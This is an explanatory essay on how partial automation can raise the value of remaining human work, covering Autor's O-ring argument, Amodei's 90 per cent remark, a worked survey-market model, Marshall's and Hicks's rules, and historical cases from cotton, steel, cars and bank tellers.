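# When automating part of a job raises the value of the human work that remains, and what this implies for AI

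## What does the argument claim?

A machine that takes over part of a job can make the rest of the job more valuable. Economists have long used this idea to explain why two centuries of labour-saving machinery have not put most people out of work, and people in the AI industry now apply it to AI. Suppose a lawyer spends most of the week reading documents to find the few that matter to a dispute, and software takes over the reading. The lawyer can then spend the week on the rest of the job, mostly planning strategy and talking to clients, so clients get better advice. The firm also spends fewer paid hours on each dispute and can charge less, so some people who used to go without a lawyer now hire one. If enough of them do, law firms will need at least as many lawyers as before, and perhaps pay them better, even though machines do most of what lawyers used to do.

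The lawyer example comes from Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Like most economists who now study automation, Gans treats a job as a bundle of tasks, which are individual activities such as checking a contract or calming a client. The argument is about partial automation, in which machines perform some of the tasks that go into a product and people must still perform the others. Under full automation, machines can perform all of them. Gans warns against crossing out each task a machine can do and concluding that the job has shrunk by that much, because the remaining tasks may expand or change character, and new ones may appear.

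Whether the others gain depends on how the tasks relate. Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of the other. Document review and legal strategy are plausibly complements: a clever plan is worth little if nobody has found the crucial email, and the email is worth little to a client whose lawyer has no time to use it. Cheap and thorough review therefore makes an hour of strategy worth more. For someone whose whole job is document review, the same software is simply a replacement. (The exact condition turns on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.)

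### What an extra hour of work is worth

An employer who buys a labour-saving machine may then want more labour, and the explanation starts with what determines pay. In the textbook account, set out in OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, an employer will pay no more for an extra hour of work than that hour adds to the firm's revenue. A worker who makes two widgets an hour, each selling for $4, brings in $8 an hour, so the employer will pay at most that much. Firms keep hiring until an extra hour of work costs as much as it brings in.

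If a machine does half of the widget maker's steps, the worker can make four widgets an hour instead of two (the numbers from here on are only an illustration). The machine costs $1 an hour to run. While widgets still sell for $4 and the wage is still $8, an extra hour of work brings in $16 and costs $9, so the employer gains $7, compared with nothing before the machine. That $7 is the profitability of the remaining work. Until wages and prices adjust, an additional worker earns the employer more than before, so every widget firm with the machine has a reason to hire. Where workers are scarce, the firms bid up workers' pay.

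The gap closes eventually, because more widgets reach the market and their price falls. How far it falls depends on the demand elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price drops by one per cent. Suppose the existing workers all stay and make twice as many widgets as before. If buyers will take them all at $3 each, an hour of work is still worth $11 after the firm has paid for the machine, and firms want more workers than they have. If the price has to drop to $1.50 to sell them all, an hour with the same machine is worth only $5, which is less than the wage, so some workers lose their jobs or take a pay cut.

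### Output per worker, pay and the number of jobs

Discussions of automation often fail to distinguish between three outcomes. Of these, output per worker rises most reliably. It doubled in both versions of the widget example, including the one where people lost their jobs, so on its own it is poor evidence of how workers fared.

Pay and employment don't have to rise together either. In the earlier case where buyers take twice as many widgets at $3, suppose plenty of people are willing to make widgets for $8 an hour. Firms then keep hiring until the extra output pushes the price down to $2.25 and an hour of work is again worth exactly $8. This adds jobs without raising pay. If no new workers are available, the number of jobs stays the same and the wage can rise to $11. Most real cases presumably fall in between.

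Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Gans gives the example of software taking over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. Fewer people can handle the exceptions and awkward problems that remain, so pay can rise while the number of clerks falls. When software instead removes the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, and employment can grow while pay drops. A headline that AI is "good for accountants" could refer to any of these outcomes.

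As OpenStax points out, there are many labour markets, one for each kind of work, each level of skill and often each region. The widget example concerns one such market, and its result does not carry over to the whole economy. The number of lawyers could fall while total employment holds steady, because clients spend what they save in legal fees on other things, which people are employed to produce. The number of lawyers could also rise without adding to total employment, if law firms only drew people out of other work.

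Popular versions of the argument tend to mix claims about existing occupations with claims about the whole economy. Fortune (2026) reported a talk that July in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI automates tasks, not jobs. Huang predicted that every job would change and that "a whole bunch of new jobs" would appear. The first prediction is about existing occupations, which on this view survive in altered form. The second is about the whole economy and could come true even if many existing occupations disappeared.

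### Autor's version

The argument in its present form owes most to *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) by David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The essay begins with earlier scares about automation. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to examine whether productivity was rising so fast that it would outrun the demand for labour. The commission concluded that it was not, and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". That phrase is almost the reverse of Huang's slogan. The commission accepted that particular jobs would go, but not that the economy would run out of work for people to do.

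Autor wanted to explain why the commission had turned out to be right. Most workplace technology aims to save labour and usually succeeds, yet it has not wiped out most employment. Autor's explanation is that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Most work draws on several inputs, such as technical skill and judgement, and a better supply of one does not remove the need for the others. When that is so, Autor argues, higher productivity in some tasks "almost necessarily" raises the economic value of the rest. The conclusion no longer follows where a firm can get by with less of the human input because it has so much of the automated one.

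Autor borrows a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, production is a chain of steps, and if any step fails, the whole product fails. Making one step more reliable is worth little when most of the others are unreliable, because the product will probably fail anyway, but it is worth a great deal when all the others work. Automation that makes some steps cheaper, faster or more dependable therefore raises the value of the steps that people still perform.

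A more valuable task does not guarantee a better-paid worker, and Autor names three factors that govern who benefits.

An individual worker gains from automation if the machine complements the tasks that worker supplies. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall as excavators spread. A bank teller who can count cash but cannot advise customers is in a similar position.

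If many people elsewhere in the economy can do the remaining tasks, they will move into the occupation and erode any pay rise. Autor doubts that newcomers usually cancel the whole gain, but cites an extreme case from Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, who studied American estate agents. When house prices rose, so many people became agents that average pay in the occupation did not improve. Because this influx was driven by house prices, the case shows how strongly entry can hold down pay, but not how often that happens after automation.

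Demand can respond in either direction. Households spent a smaller share of their income on food as farming became vastly more productive, but a larger share on health as medical technology improved. Autor includes the effect of rising incomes as well as falling prices, since people who grow richer buy more of some things and hardly more of others. Even when an industry shrinks as it becomes more productive, the money its customers save can create work elsewhere. Cars ended most of the trades that served horse travel, and roadside motels and fast food grew up to serve motorists.

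Autor did not present this as a law, and he warns readers not to treat his main example, the bank teller after the arrival of the cash machine, as typical. The essay also relies on his view in 2015 that tasks requiring flexibility, common sense and judgement would remain very hard to automate. That view does not follow from the O-ring reasoning, which explains why the remaining human tasks gain value but not which tasks will remain or for how long. Autor does not consider until near the end the possibility that machines make human labour superfluous, and he treats it as a different problem, in which society would be very rich and people would have to settle who owned the wealth and how to share it.

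### Amodei's ninety per cent

The version now in circulation comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei made the argument at a company event in New York on 5 May 2026. Amodei said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining tenth, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He credited the economists Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, and Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo. The remark attracted attention because Amodei had spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

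Amodei attached two older ideas to it. Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. Applied to work, it means that the tasks people still do limit the pace of everything else, which makes those tasks valuable. The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines came to use it more efficiently. Applied to work, it means that when a service gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the total work involved increases. The first idea covers complementarity and the second covers demand. Neither covers the supply of workers, the remaining factor on Autor's list, so the two ideas don't predict what happens to pay.

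Taken literally, the tenfold figure refers to output per worker. It holds only if the automated tasks take none of the worker's time, even for checking, and the worker can usefully spend the whole day on the remaining tenth of the job. For "everyone" to stay employed, customers must then buy ten times as much as before. If they buy three times as much, three workers out of ten can supply it.

Amodei had made a broader claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, the other tenth gives people so much leverage that their pay rises and new jobs appear, enough to keep almost everyone employed. He expected this to stop applying in the long run, as AI became very capable and cheap. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, gives a fuller account based on farming. Amodei writes that farmers' wages, and perhaps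 their numbers, rose while machines took over more and more of the work. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course.

So Amodei's remark of May 2026 was less of a change of mind than it sounded. A month later, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he repeated the warning about entry-level jobs. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes him repeating the 90 per cent case and adding that "eventually it gets close to 100%", after which someone has to find those workers something else to do.

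Gans finds that two outcomes are possible even with the 90 per cent automation in the remark. In one, lawyers spend their whole day on the remaining tenth of the job, the service becomes better and cheaper, and demand for it may rise. In the other, lawyers just have less legal work to do, and firms employ fewer of them. Amodei acknowledged something similar at the May event, saying that "companies have a choice" between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources, which takes creativity. But this is only partly a choice, because a firm can do more only if somebody will buy the extra work. A firm that keeps all its lawyers without finding new clients will have higher costs than a rival that lets most of them go.

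## Why can automating some tasks make the others worth more?

A firm that automates part of its work needs fewer hours of labour for each thing it sells, so if sales stay the same, it needs fewer people. The English economist John A. Hobson argued in 1893 that this holds even after counting the workers who build, maintain and run the new machine, because a machine that used as much labour as it displaced would save nothing. Any gain for workers therefore has to come from extra sales. For a single market, simple algebra shows how large the extra sales must be, depending on how much of the work machines take over, how much cheaper they are than people, and how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

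### Setting up the market

This example uses made-up numbers and standard assumptions. Suppose a house survey takes ten hours of human work at $40 an hour and has no other costs. Competition between firms keeps the price at $400. Buyers order 1,000 surveys a week, which makes 10,000 hours of work. Every survey requires inspecting the roof, checking the records and writing the report in fixed proportions, so extra record-checking can't make up for a missing roof inspection.

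Machines then take over some of the tasks. The automated share, s, is the fraction of the original human work that they do. The relative machine cost, ρ, is the machine's cost for a piece of work divided by what a person cost for the same work. If a machine does for $10 what a person did in an hour for $40, ρ is 0.25. With one hour in ten automated, a survey needs nine hours of human work, costing $360, and $10 of machine time. Competition brings the price down to $370.

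In general, human time per survey falls to 1 − s of its old level. If the wage stays at $40, the price falls to 1 − s(1 − ρ) of its old level. How many more surveys people then buy depends on the demand elasticity, η. For convenience, the calculation assumes that η is the same at every price, which becomes hard to believe when the price falls a long way.

### If workers can enter freely

Suppose first that plenty of people are able and willing to do surveys for $40 an hour. The wage then stays put and the number of jobs does all the adjusting. Total employment is the human time in each survey multiplied by the number of surveys, so, relative to its old level, it becomes

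employment = (1 − s) × [1 − s(1 − ρ)]^(−η)

With η at 2, the drop in price from $400 to $370 raises orders from 1,000 to about 1,169. Each order needs nine hours, so total hours come to about 10,520 and employment rises by 5 per cent. With the same machine but η at 0.5, orders rise only to about 1,040 and employment falls by 6 per cent.

Economists call the loss of hours on each survey the displacement effect, and the extra work that lower costs bring in the productivity effect. When s is small, it is easy to compare them. Automating one per cent of the work removes one per cent of the hours per survey. It also lowers the price by (1 − ρ) per cent, which raises orders by η(1 − ρ) per cent. Employment therefore rises only if

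η(1 − ρ) > 1

At ρ = 0.25, the elasticity of demand has to exceed 1.33. An elasticity just above 1 is enough only if the machine costs nothing to run, though people usually have that threshold in mind when they say that automation creates jobs if demand is elastic. The widget maker described earlier fits the same formula, with s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.125, and the number of jobs there grows if η is above about 1.2.

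### If the number of workers is fixed

If surveyors need years of training, firms can't quickly find more of them, so the supply of work stays at 10,000 hours a week and pay adjusts instead. When each survey takes nine hours of human work, the same people complete 1,111 surveys a week, and the price has to fall until all of them sell. With η at 2, it falls to about $379. The firm pays $10 for the machine and has $369 left for nine hours of work, or just over $41 an hour, which is nearly 3 per cent more than before.

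Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), gave the rule behind this subtraction. The most that anyone will offer for one input is the price of the finished product minus the cost of the other things needed to make it. Applied to the survey market, the rule gives

wage = [(1 − s)^(1/η) − sρ] / (1 − s)

again relative to its old level. The first term in the square brackets is the price at which the larger output sells, the second is the machine's cost, and dividing by 1 − s spreads what remains over the human hours in each survey.

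For a small s, the wage changes by roughly s × (1 − ρ − 1/η), which is positive when η(1 − ρ) is greater than 1. This is the same condition as before because both cases depend on whether firms want more hours of work at the old wage of $40 than they used to. As in the widget example, the supply of workers then determines how much of the result is more jobs and how much is higher pay.

The wage formula applies only while it gives a wage at or above the machine's cost, which is $10 an hour in this example. Below that, people would be cheaper than the machine, so firms would give them back tasks it had been doing. This keeps the wage from falling below $10, a quarter of the old pay, even when the formula gives a lower or negative number.

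### Why a small share can help where a large one hurts

The table continues the example, with the machine still at $10. The jobs columns assume free entry at $40 an hour, and the pay columns assume a fixed number of workers.

| Share of the work automated | Price at the old wage | Jobs, η = 2 | Pay, η = 2 | Jobs, η = 0.5 | Pay, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $370 | +5% | +3% | −6% | −13% |
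| 50% | $250 | +28% | +16% | −37% | −75% |
| 67% | $200 | +33% | +23% | −53% | −75% |
| 90% | $130 | −5% | −9% | −82% | −75% |
| 100% | $100 | −100% | −75% | −100% | −75% |

With elastic demand, employment rises and then falls as machines do more of the work. It peaks when machines do two thirds of the work, by which point the price has halved, orders have quadrupled and there are a third more jobs. It returns to its original level when machines do eight ninths of the work, and reaches zero when they do all of it. Pay follows a similar path. It peaks at 25 per cent above its original level when machines do three quarters of the work, and falls below its original level once they do more than eight ninths.

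The hump exists because each further 10 percentage points of automation removes a larger share of the remaining human work. Going from zero to 10 per cent cuts the human time in a survey by a tenth, from ten hours to nine, while going from 80 to 90 per cent halves it, from two hours to one. Orders would have to double to keep everyone busy after that second step, but they rise by only about 50 per cent. This is because more than half of the price is by then the cost of the machines, so the price falls only from $160 to $130. It can't fall below $100, even if the human time per survey falls to zero.

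Amodei's case of 90 per cent automation falls just past the break-even point in this example. Buyers order about nine and a half times as many surveys as before, but employment still shrinks because each survey needs only a tenth of the human time. House buyers probably wouldn't order nine times as many surveys at any price. If demand becomes less elastic as surveys get cheaper, employment starts to fall at a lower level of automation than the table shows.

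The height of the hump depends heavily on how much the machine costs. At $4 an hour instead of $10, with η still at 2, employment peaks at 2.8 times its old level, when machines do about 89 per cent of the work. At $16, it peaks when machines do a third of the work, with a gain of only 4 per cent. At $20, employment falls from the start. If the machine costs nothing, employment keeps growing until the last human task is automated, then drops to zero at once, so the drop could not be predicted from the trend in employment.

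The English economist John Hicks drew a similar distinction for the whole economy in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*. He called an invention labour-saving if it raises the output added by an extra unit of capital by a larger percentage than the output added by an extra worker. Such an invention may still raise the output an extra worker adds, and only a "very labour-saving" one lowers it.

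Even a small amount of automation can reduce jobs and pay. In the columns for inelastic demand, both fall from the first step. An expensive machine has the same effect even where demand is elastic. Pascual Restrepo's research review, *Automation* (2023), calls technologies "so-so" when they replace people but save little money. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It argues that workers should hope any AI that takes over their tasks is far better than they are, because one that is only marginally better could put people out of work without making anything noticeably cheaper. This holds in the survey market as long as some tasks still need people and demand is elastic enough. With inelastic demand, even a free machine leaves fewer jobs than there were at the start, though more than a costly machine would.

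### The informal version and its rebuttal

Most people learn the argument without the algebra, often as the Jevons paradox. *The Coal Question* is about fuel, but Jevons introduced his paradox with labour. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", until demand for the cheaper products increases employment again. His example was seamstresses, who he thought had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived and had perhaps never been harmed by it.

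In Jevons's best-known example, Scottish iron furnaces came to use less than a third as much coal per ton of iron, yet the industry's total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold, when a little over threefold would have kept coal use level. Cheaper iron can't explain all of that growth, because Britain was also building its railways in those decades. Jevons allowed that coal use does not always rebound within a single industry, but he made a separate argument about the economy as a whole, that growth in other industries would then make up the difference.

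In two forum posts, a blogger who writes as Closed Limelike Curves set out the modern informal version of the argument and then attacked it. The first post, *Thank You, Old Man Jevons, For My Job*, is labelled "half-truth" and describes a machine that lets the same people do 20 per cent more work. An extra hour of labour then brings in 20 per cent more revenue, however many hours a firm already employs, so employers want more labour, and both jobs and wages go up. The post ends by inviting readers to find the mistake. One reader pointed out that if demand is not elastic, the firm is left with unsold goods and would do better to cut staff.

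In the sequel, *Old Man Jevons Can't Save You Now*, Closed Limelike Curves concedes that the first post assumed prices stay the same. A central bank can hold the average price level steady, but not the price of each product, so if the improvement is concentrated in one market, prices there will fall. Employers will then want more labour only if output per worker rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. The sequel adds that the whole approach fails for a machine that can do everything better than a person, because such a machine competes with workers instead of making them more productive.

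The rebuttal is right about prices but overstates how much the size of the improvement matters. It suggests that constant prices are a fair approximation for a 1 per cent improvement and a bad one for 20 per cent. That is reasonable for a single firm in a large market but not for a whole market, because the gain to workers from a 1 per cent improvement is just as small as the change in price. If η is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in output lowers the price by about 2 per cent, and workers lose. Neither post subtracts the cost of running the machine, and doing so would make the condition for workers to gain even stricter.

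Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has since applied the informal version to AI, writing that "Jevons paradox is coming to knowledge work" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expects AI to go mostly into work that nobody does today, such as contracts that no one would have reviewed and software projects that no one would have started. This is a forecast that η is large. It doesn't include an estimate of s, and how many people the new work employs depends on how much of each contract review or software project still needs a person.

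### Relaxing the assumptions

The survey market is simpler than any real one. Most of the simplifications flatter the argument.

Human work is rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up 60 per cent of the price of a survey, and travel, insurance and rent make up the rest. Automating a tenth of the human work at ρ = 0.25 then lowers the price by 4.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent if human work were the only cost. With η at 2, employment falls by about 1 per cent instead of rising by 5 per cent. A small amount of automation would add jobs only if η were above 2.2. In an industry where wages are a minor cost, automating labour hardly lowers the price, even if the automation is very cheap.

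Tasks can also stand in for one another, at least a little. If photographs from a drone become almost free, a firm might sell a survey with many more photographs and a shorter visit by a surveyor. The measure of this is the substitution between tasks, σ, which is zero when the proportions are fixed and rises as it gets easier to make up for less of one task with more of another. Restrepo gives the general formula for a small amount of automation at unchanged wages:

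change in employment = (η − σ) × productivity gain − displacement

The productivity gain is the percentage fall in the cost of the product, and displacement is the percentage of human work that machines take over. With fixed proportions, and with human work as the only cost at the start, the formula reduces to η(1 − ρ) > 1. Substitution makes the condition harder to meet, because firms respond to cheap machine work partly by using more of it in place of people. With ρ still at 0.25, the elasticity of demand must exceed 1.33 when σ is 0, 1.5 when σ is 0.5, 1.7 when σ is 1 and 2.3 when σ is 2. This threshold rises more slowly than σ because firms that can substitute more easily also save more money. Economists usually count tasks as complements when σ is below 1, but even then the people who do the remaining tasks can lose work if buyers don't respond enough to the lower price.

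Competition matters because it turns a lower cost into a lower price. In Jevons's account of the iron trade, a saving first raises profits, and the price of iron falls and demand grows only after those profits attract new capital. A firm that can keep rivals out may leave its price unchanged. Its sales then don't change either, and automating a tenth of the work removes a tenth of the jobs. Most firms with market power would cut their price somewhat, because a lower cost gives even a monopolist a reason to sell more. When η is the same at every price, a monopolist's most profitable price is a fixed multiple of cost, so the price falls by the same percentage as it would under competition and the result still holds. When demand is a straight line, the monopolist passes on only half of each dollar saved. If the price of a survey falls by half the percentage that its cost does, then at η = 2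 automating a tenth of the work lowers employment by 3 per cent.

The last change, which works in the other direction, is that machines often get cheaper after firms adopt them. This makes the product cheaper without displacing any more human work, so with fixed proportions employment can only rise. Restrepo distinguishes this from new automation and finds that it raises employment whenever η is greater than σ. This condition is easier to meet than the one for new automation because there is no displacement to offset.

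With 90 per cent of the survey work automated and η at 2, a fall in the machine's cost from $10 to $4 raises employment from 95 per cent of its original level to 280 per cent. With η at 0.5, employment rises only from 18 to 23 per cent of its original level.

So the same technology can hurt workers first and help them later. A firm has a reason to adopt a machine as soon as it is slightly cheaper than a person. At that point the saving is tiny, but the machine replaces all the human labour in the tasks it takes over. If a machine takes over a tenth of the survey work at $38 an hour, employment falls by 9 per cent with η at 2. As the machine gets cheaper, employment recovers, and it passes its original level once the machine costs a little under $20 an hour. This assumes that cheaper machines do not also take over more tasks. In practice they often will, because work that was not worth automating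 at $38 may be worth automating at $10. The market then moves along the hump as the share of automated tasks grows, while cheaper machines raise the hump's peak.

### Marshall's and Hicks's rules

Economists had worked out much of this before anyone applied it to computers. Marshall called the demand for an input "derived", because builders want plasterers only as long as people want houses. He gave four conditions under which plasterers could raise their pay a great deal by withholding their work, for example in a strike. There must be nobody else who can do the plastering at a moderate price, house buyers must be willing to pay much more rather than go without, and plasterers' wages must be a small part of the cost of a house. The other trades must also accept lower pay when building slows down, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

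A plasterers' strike reduces the number of houses finished, whereas a machine that takes over part of a surveyor's job lets the same surveyors finish more surveys. Inelastic demand therefore helps workers who withhold their labor but hurts workers when a machine lets them produce more per hour. The condition about the other trades has a counterpart in the supply of machines. The survey example assumes that firms can get as many machines as they like at $10 an hour. If machines are hard to supply, their price rises as output grows, and their owners take part of the gain that would otherwise go to surveyors or buyers.

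When automation reduces labour's share of costs, a pay rise can eliminate fewer jobs. *Notes on Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2017), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the modern formula. If k is labour's share of costs, a 1 per cent rise in the wage reduces the amount of labour firms want by (1 − k)σ + kη per cent, where σ measures how easily firms can replace labour with other inputs and η measures how strongly demand for the product responds to its price. In the survey market before automation, k is 1 and η is 2, so a 1 per cent pay rise eliminates 2 per cent of the jobs. With 90 per cent of the work automated, human work is less than a third of the cost, and the same pay rise eliminates only about 0.6 per cent of the jobs. The remaining surveyors can more easily ask for higher pay, provided that newcomers can't undercut them and machines can't do the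 last tenth of the work. A licensed profession might meet both conditions for a while.

Hicks showed that having a small share of costs helps workers, or that it is "important to be unimportant", only when buyers can switch away from the product more easily than firms can switch away from the input (η > σ). If firms can easily replace the workers and buyers have no alternative to the product, a small share of costs weakens the workers' position.

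Later economists found faults in these rules. Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, showed that they can give wrong answers when cost shares are allowed to change, except in special cases. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found an error in Hicks's derivation and concluded that Marshall's rule about substitutes does not always hold. The survey calculations don't depend on Hicks's formula, and they recalculate the cost shares at every level of automation. But the criticisms are a good reason not to apply the rules to large changes such as 90 per cent automation.

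### One firm or the whole market

The same formula can give opposite results for a firm and its industry, because η differs between them. A survey firm that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals, so its sales respond far more to price than total demand for surveys does. Suppose η is 4 for one firm and 0.5 for the whole market. If that firm alone automates a tenth of the work, at ρ = 0.25, its employment grows by about 23 per cent, largely at its rivals' expense. Once every firm has done the same and prices have fallen across the market, total employment is down by 6 per cent.

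Restrepo warns that studies comparing firms that automate with firms that don't can be misread in this way. A manager may truthfully report hiring more people after automating even as the occupation shrinks. The elasticity that matters for the number of jobs in an occupation is that of demand across the whole market. But the demand elasticity for one product isn't enough to determine what happens to wages across the economy.

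## Does demand grow enough to keep people employed?

Whether automation adds jobs to an industry depends largely on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. No established figure exists for services that AI is only starting to make cheaper. In the best-documented cases from older industries with a long history of automation, falling prices increased demand strongly for decades, then had almost no further effect.

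### Cotton, steel and cars

James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) uses long records of the American cotton, steel and car industries, with cotton going back to the early nineteenth century. It measures consumption as physical output (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel and numbers of vehicles) plus net imports. Output per hour of work grew fairly steadily, by 2.9 per cent a year in cotton, 2.4 per cent in steel and 1.4 per cent in cars. Employment rose for decades in all three industries and then fell. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

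Productivity in cotton and steel grew at similar rates when the industries were adding jobs and when they were losing them, so the pace of automation can't explain why employment began to fall. Bessen attributes the change to demand. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour as before. In the late twentieth century, output per hour kept rising, but consumption hardly responded.

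To explain the change, Bessen ranks the possible uses of cloth by their value to buyers, an idea he takes from the French engineer Jules Dupuit. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the most valuable uses, and a price cut makes many more uses worth buying it for. In *Automation and jobs*, a plain summary of the work, Bessen notes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full wardrobes and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so a lower price could add few new uses. Economists call this saturation. For several common distributions of these values, Bessen proves that the demand elasticity is above 1 at high prices and falls below 1 at low ones. In the simplest case, it is proportional to the price, so halving the price reduces an elasticity of 1.5 to 0.75.

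Bessen then fitted a curve of this kind to consumption per person, and read off the elasticity at each end of the period.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Jobs grow in Bessen's model whenever the elasticity of demand is above 1. The survey market needed a higher elasticity because the cost of the machines kept the price from falling as fast as the hours. In cotton and steel, the price fell roughly in step with the labour needed for each yard or ton. Saturation gives a second reason for employment to rise and then fall. Employment in the survey market followed that pattern even though the elasticity never changed, and saturation makes the fall come sooner.

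Bessen's predictions closely fit actual employment, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Employment is output divided by output per worker, so any curve that tracks consumption will also track jobs. His employment figures also multiply consumption per person by population, so part of the long rise came from population growth. Customers were also getting richer as prices fell. Bessen answers that prices changed far more than incomes did. From 1810 to 2011, income per person rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold. The exact elasticities are somewhat uncertain, but demand clearly flattened in all three industries.

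Foreign competition explains some of the job losses, though less than people often assume. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those lost in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, this accounted for only about a third of the losses in textiles, mainly because the clothing makers that had bought American cloth lost out to foreign rivals.

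All three industries make goods, but most people now work in services. Bessen also compared 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. Outside manufacturing, heavier computer use was associated with employment growth about 1 percentage point a year faster. In manufacturing, it was associated with losses of about 3 per cent a year. This fits the idea that demand for services was less saturated, but the evidence is weak. When Bessen allowed for fixed differences between industries, computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups, though the gap between them remained.

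### Bank tellers

The most popular example of a job that survived automation is the bank teller. Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine in 1969, and *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) puts the number of machines at about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (David Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter. Banks cut the average number of tellers per branch from 21 to about 13.

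A branch with fewer tellers was cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers as a group kept their jobs. Oks quotes Autor's figures for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards, which gave banks another reason to keep them.

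Taken at face value, those two figures imply a small fall in teller jobs rather than growth. If 40 per cent more branches each have a third fewer tellers, the total falls by about 7 per cent. An August 2026 article in Fortune, which offers the story as a guide to AI, calls teller employment "broadly stable" from 1980 to 2010. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. Both could be right if most of the growth came in the 1970s, before the machines were common.

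Banks also opened new branches because deregulation in the same years allowed them to do so where the law had previously stopped them. Without deregulation, cash machines might have reduced the number of tellers, so the case is weak evidence about how demand responds to price.

Popular versions of the bank teller story tend to leave out the later fall in teller jobs. America had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. US Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, but Oks replies that this stopped being true years ago. Cash machines had finished spreading long before this, and Oks attributes the decline to the smartphone, which let customers check balances and pay in cheques without visiting a branch. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30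 per cent. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

Branch closures can't explain the whole decline. Full-time tellers fell by half, so the branches that stayed open must have lost around a third of their tellers, presumably because fewer people came in. Oks may also overstate the iPhone's effect. One of his readers pointed out that many Americans were already banking online from a computer in 2005. Oks acknowledges the earlier websites but thinks the phone was decisive, and the timing supports his view, since teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007.

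### Losing a job that nobody automated

Oks concludes that the cash machine took over some of the teller's tasks, while the phone removed the reason for having a teller. The cash machine lowered the price of a branch visit, whereas the phone made people want fewer visits at any price. Elasticity measures how demand responds to price, so it doesn't capture the phone's effect. Surveyors could lose their jobs in the same way if lenders stopped asking for surveys, even if no machine ever inspected a roof.

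The two are harder to separate than Oks suggests. A phone that deposits a cheque from a photograph does a task that tellers used to do. But tellers' remaining work, such as selling loans across the counter, depended on customers coming into the branch, so the phone could put that work at risk even if it was no good at selling loans.

Many occupations have disappeared because demand for their work fell. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found only one, the lift operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams, and boarding-house keepers because people stopped living in boarding houses. American production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 because people switched to cars.

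Something similar may be happening in finance now. Adams (2026) reports in *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks* that Chime and Visa both cited AI when they cut staff in July 2026. Adams writes that AI is making some of the work less necessary by changing how customers reach financial products, and that bots usually aren't replacing the workers directly.

Oks expects AI to displace few workers as long as firms fit it into jobs designed for people, and many more once they build organisations around it. But bank tellers are only one case, and where demand is inelastic, even fitting AI into existing jobs reduces employment.

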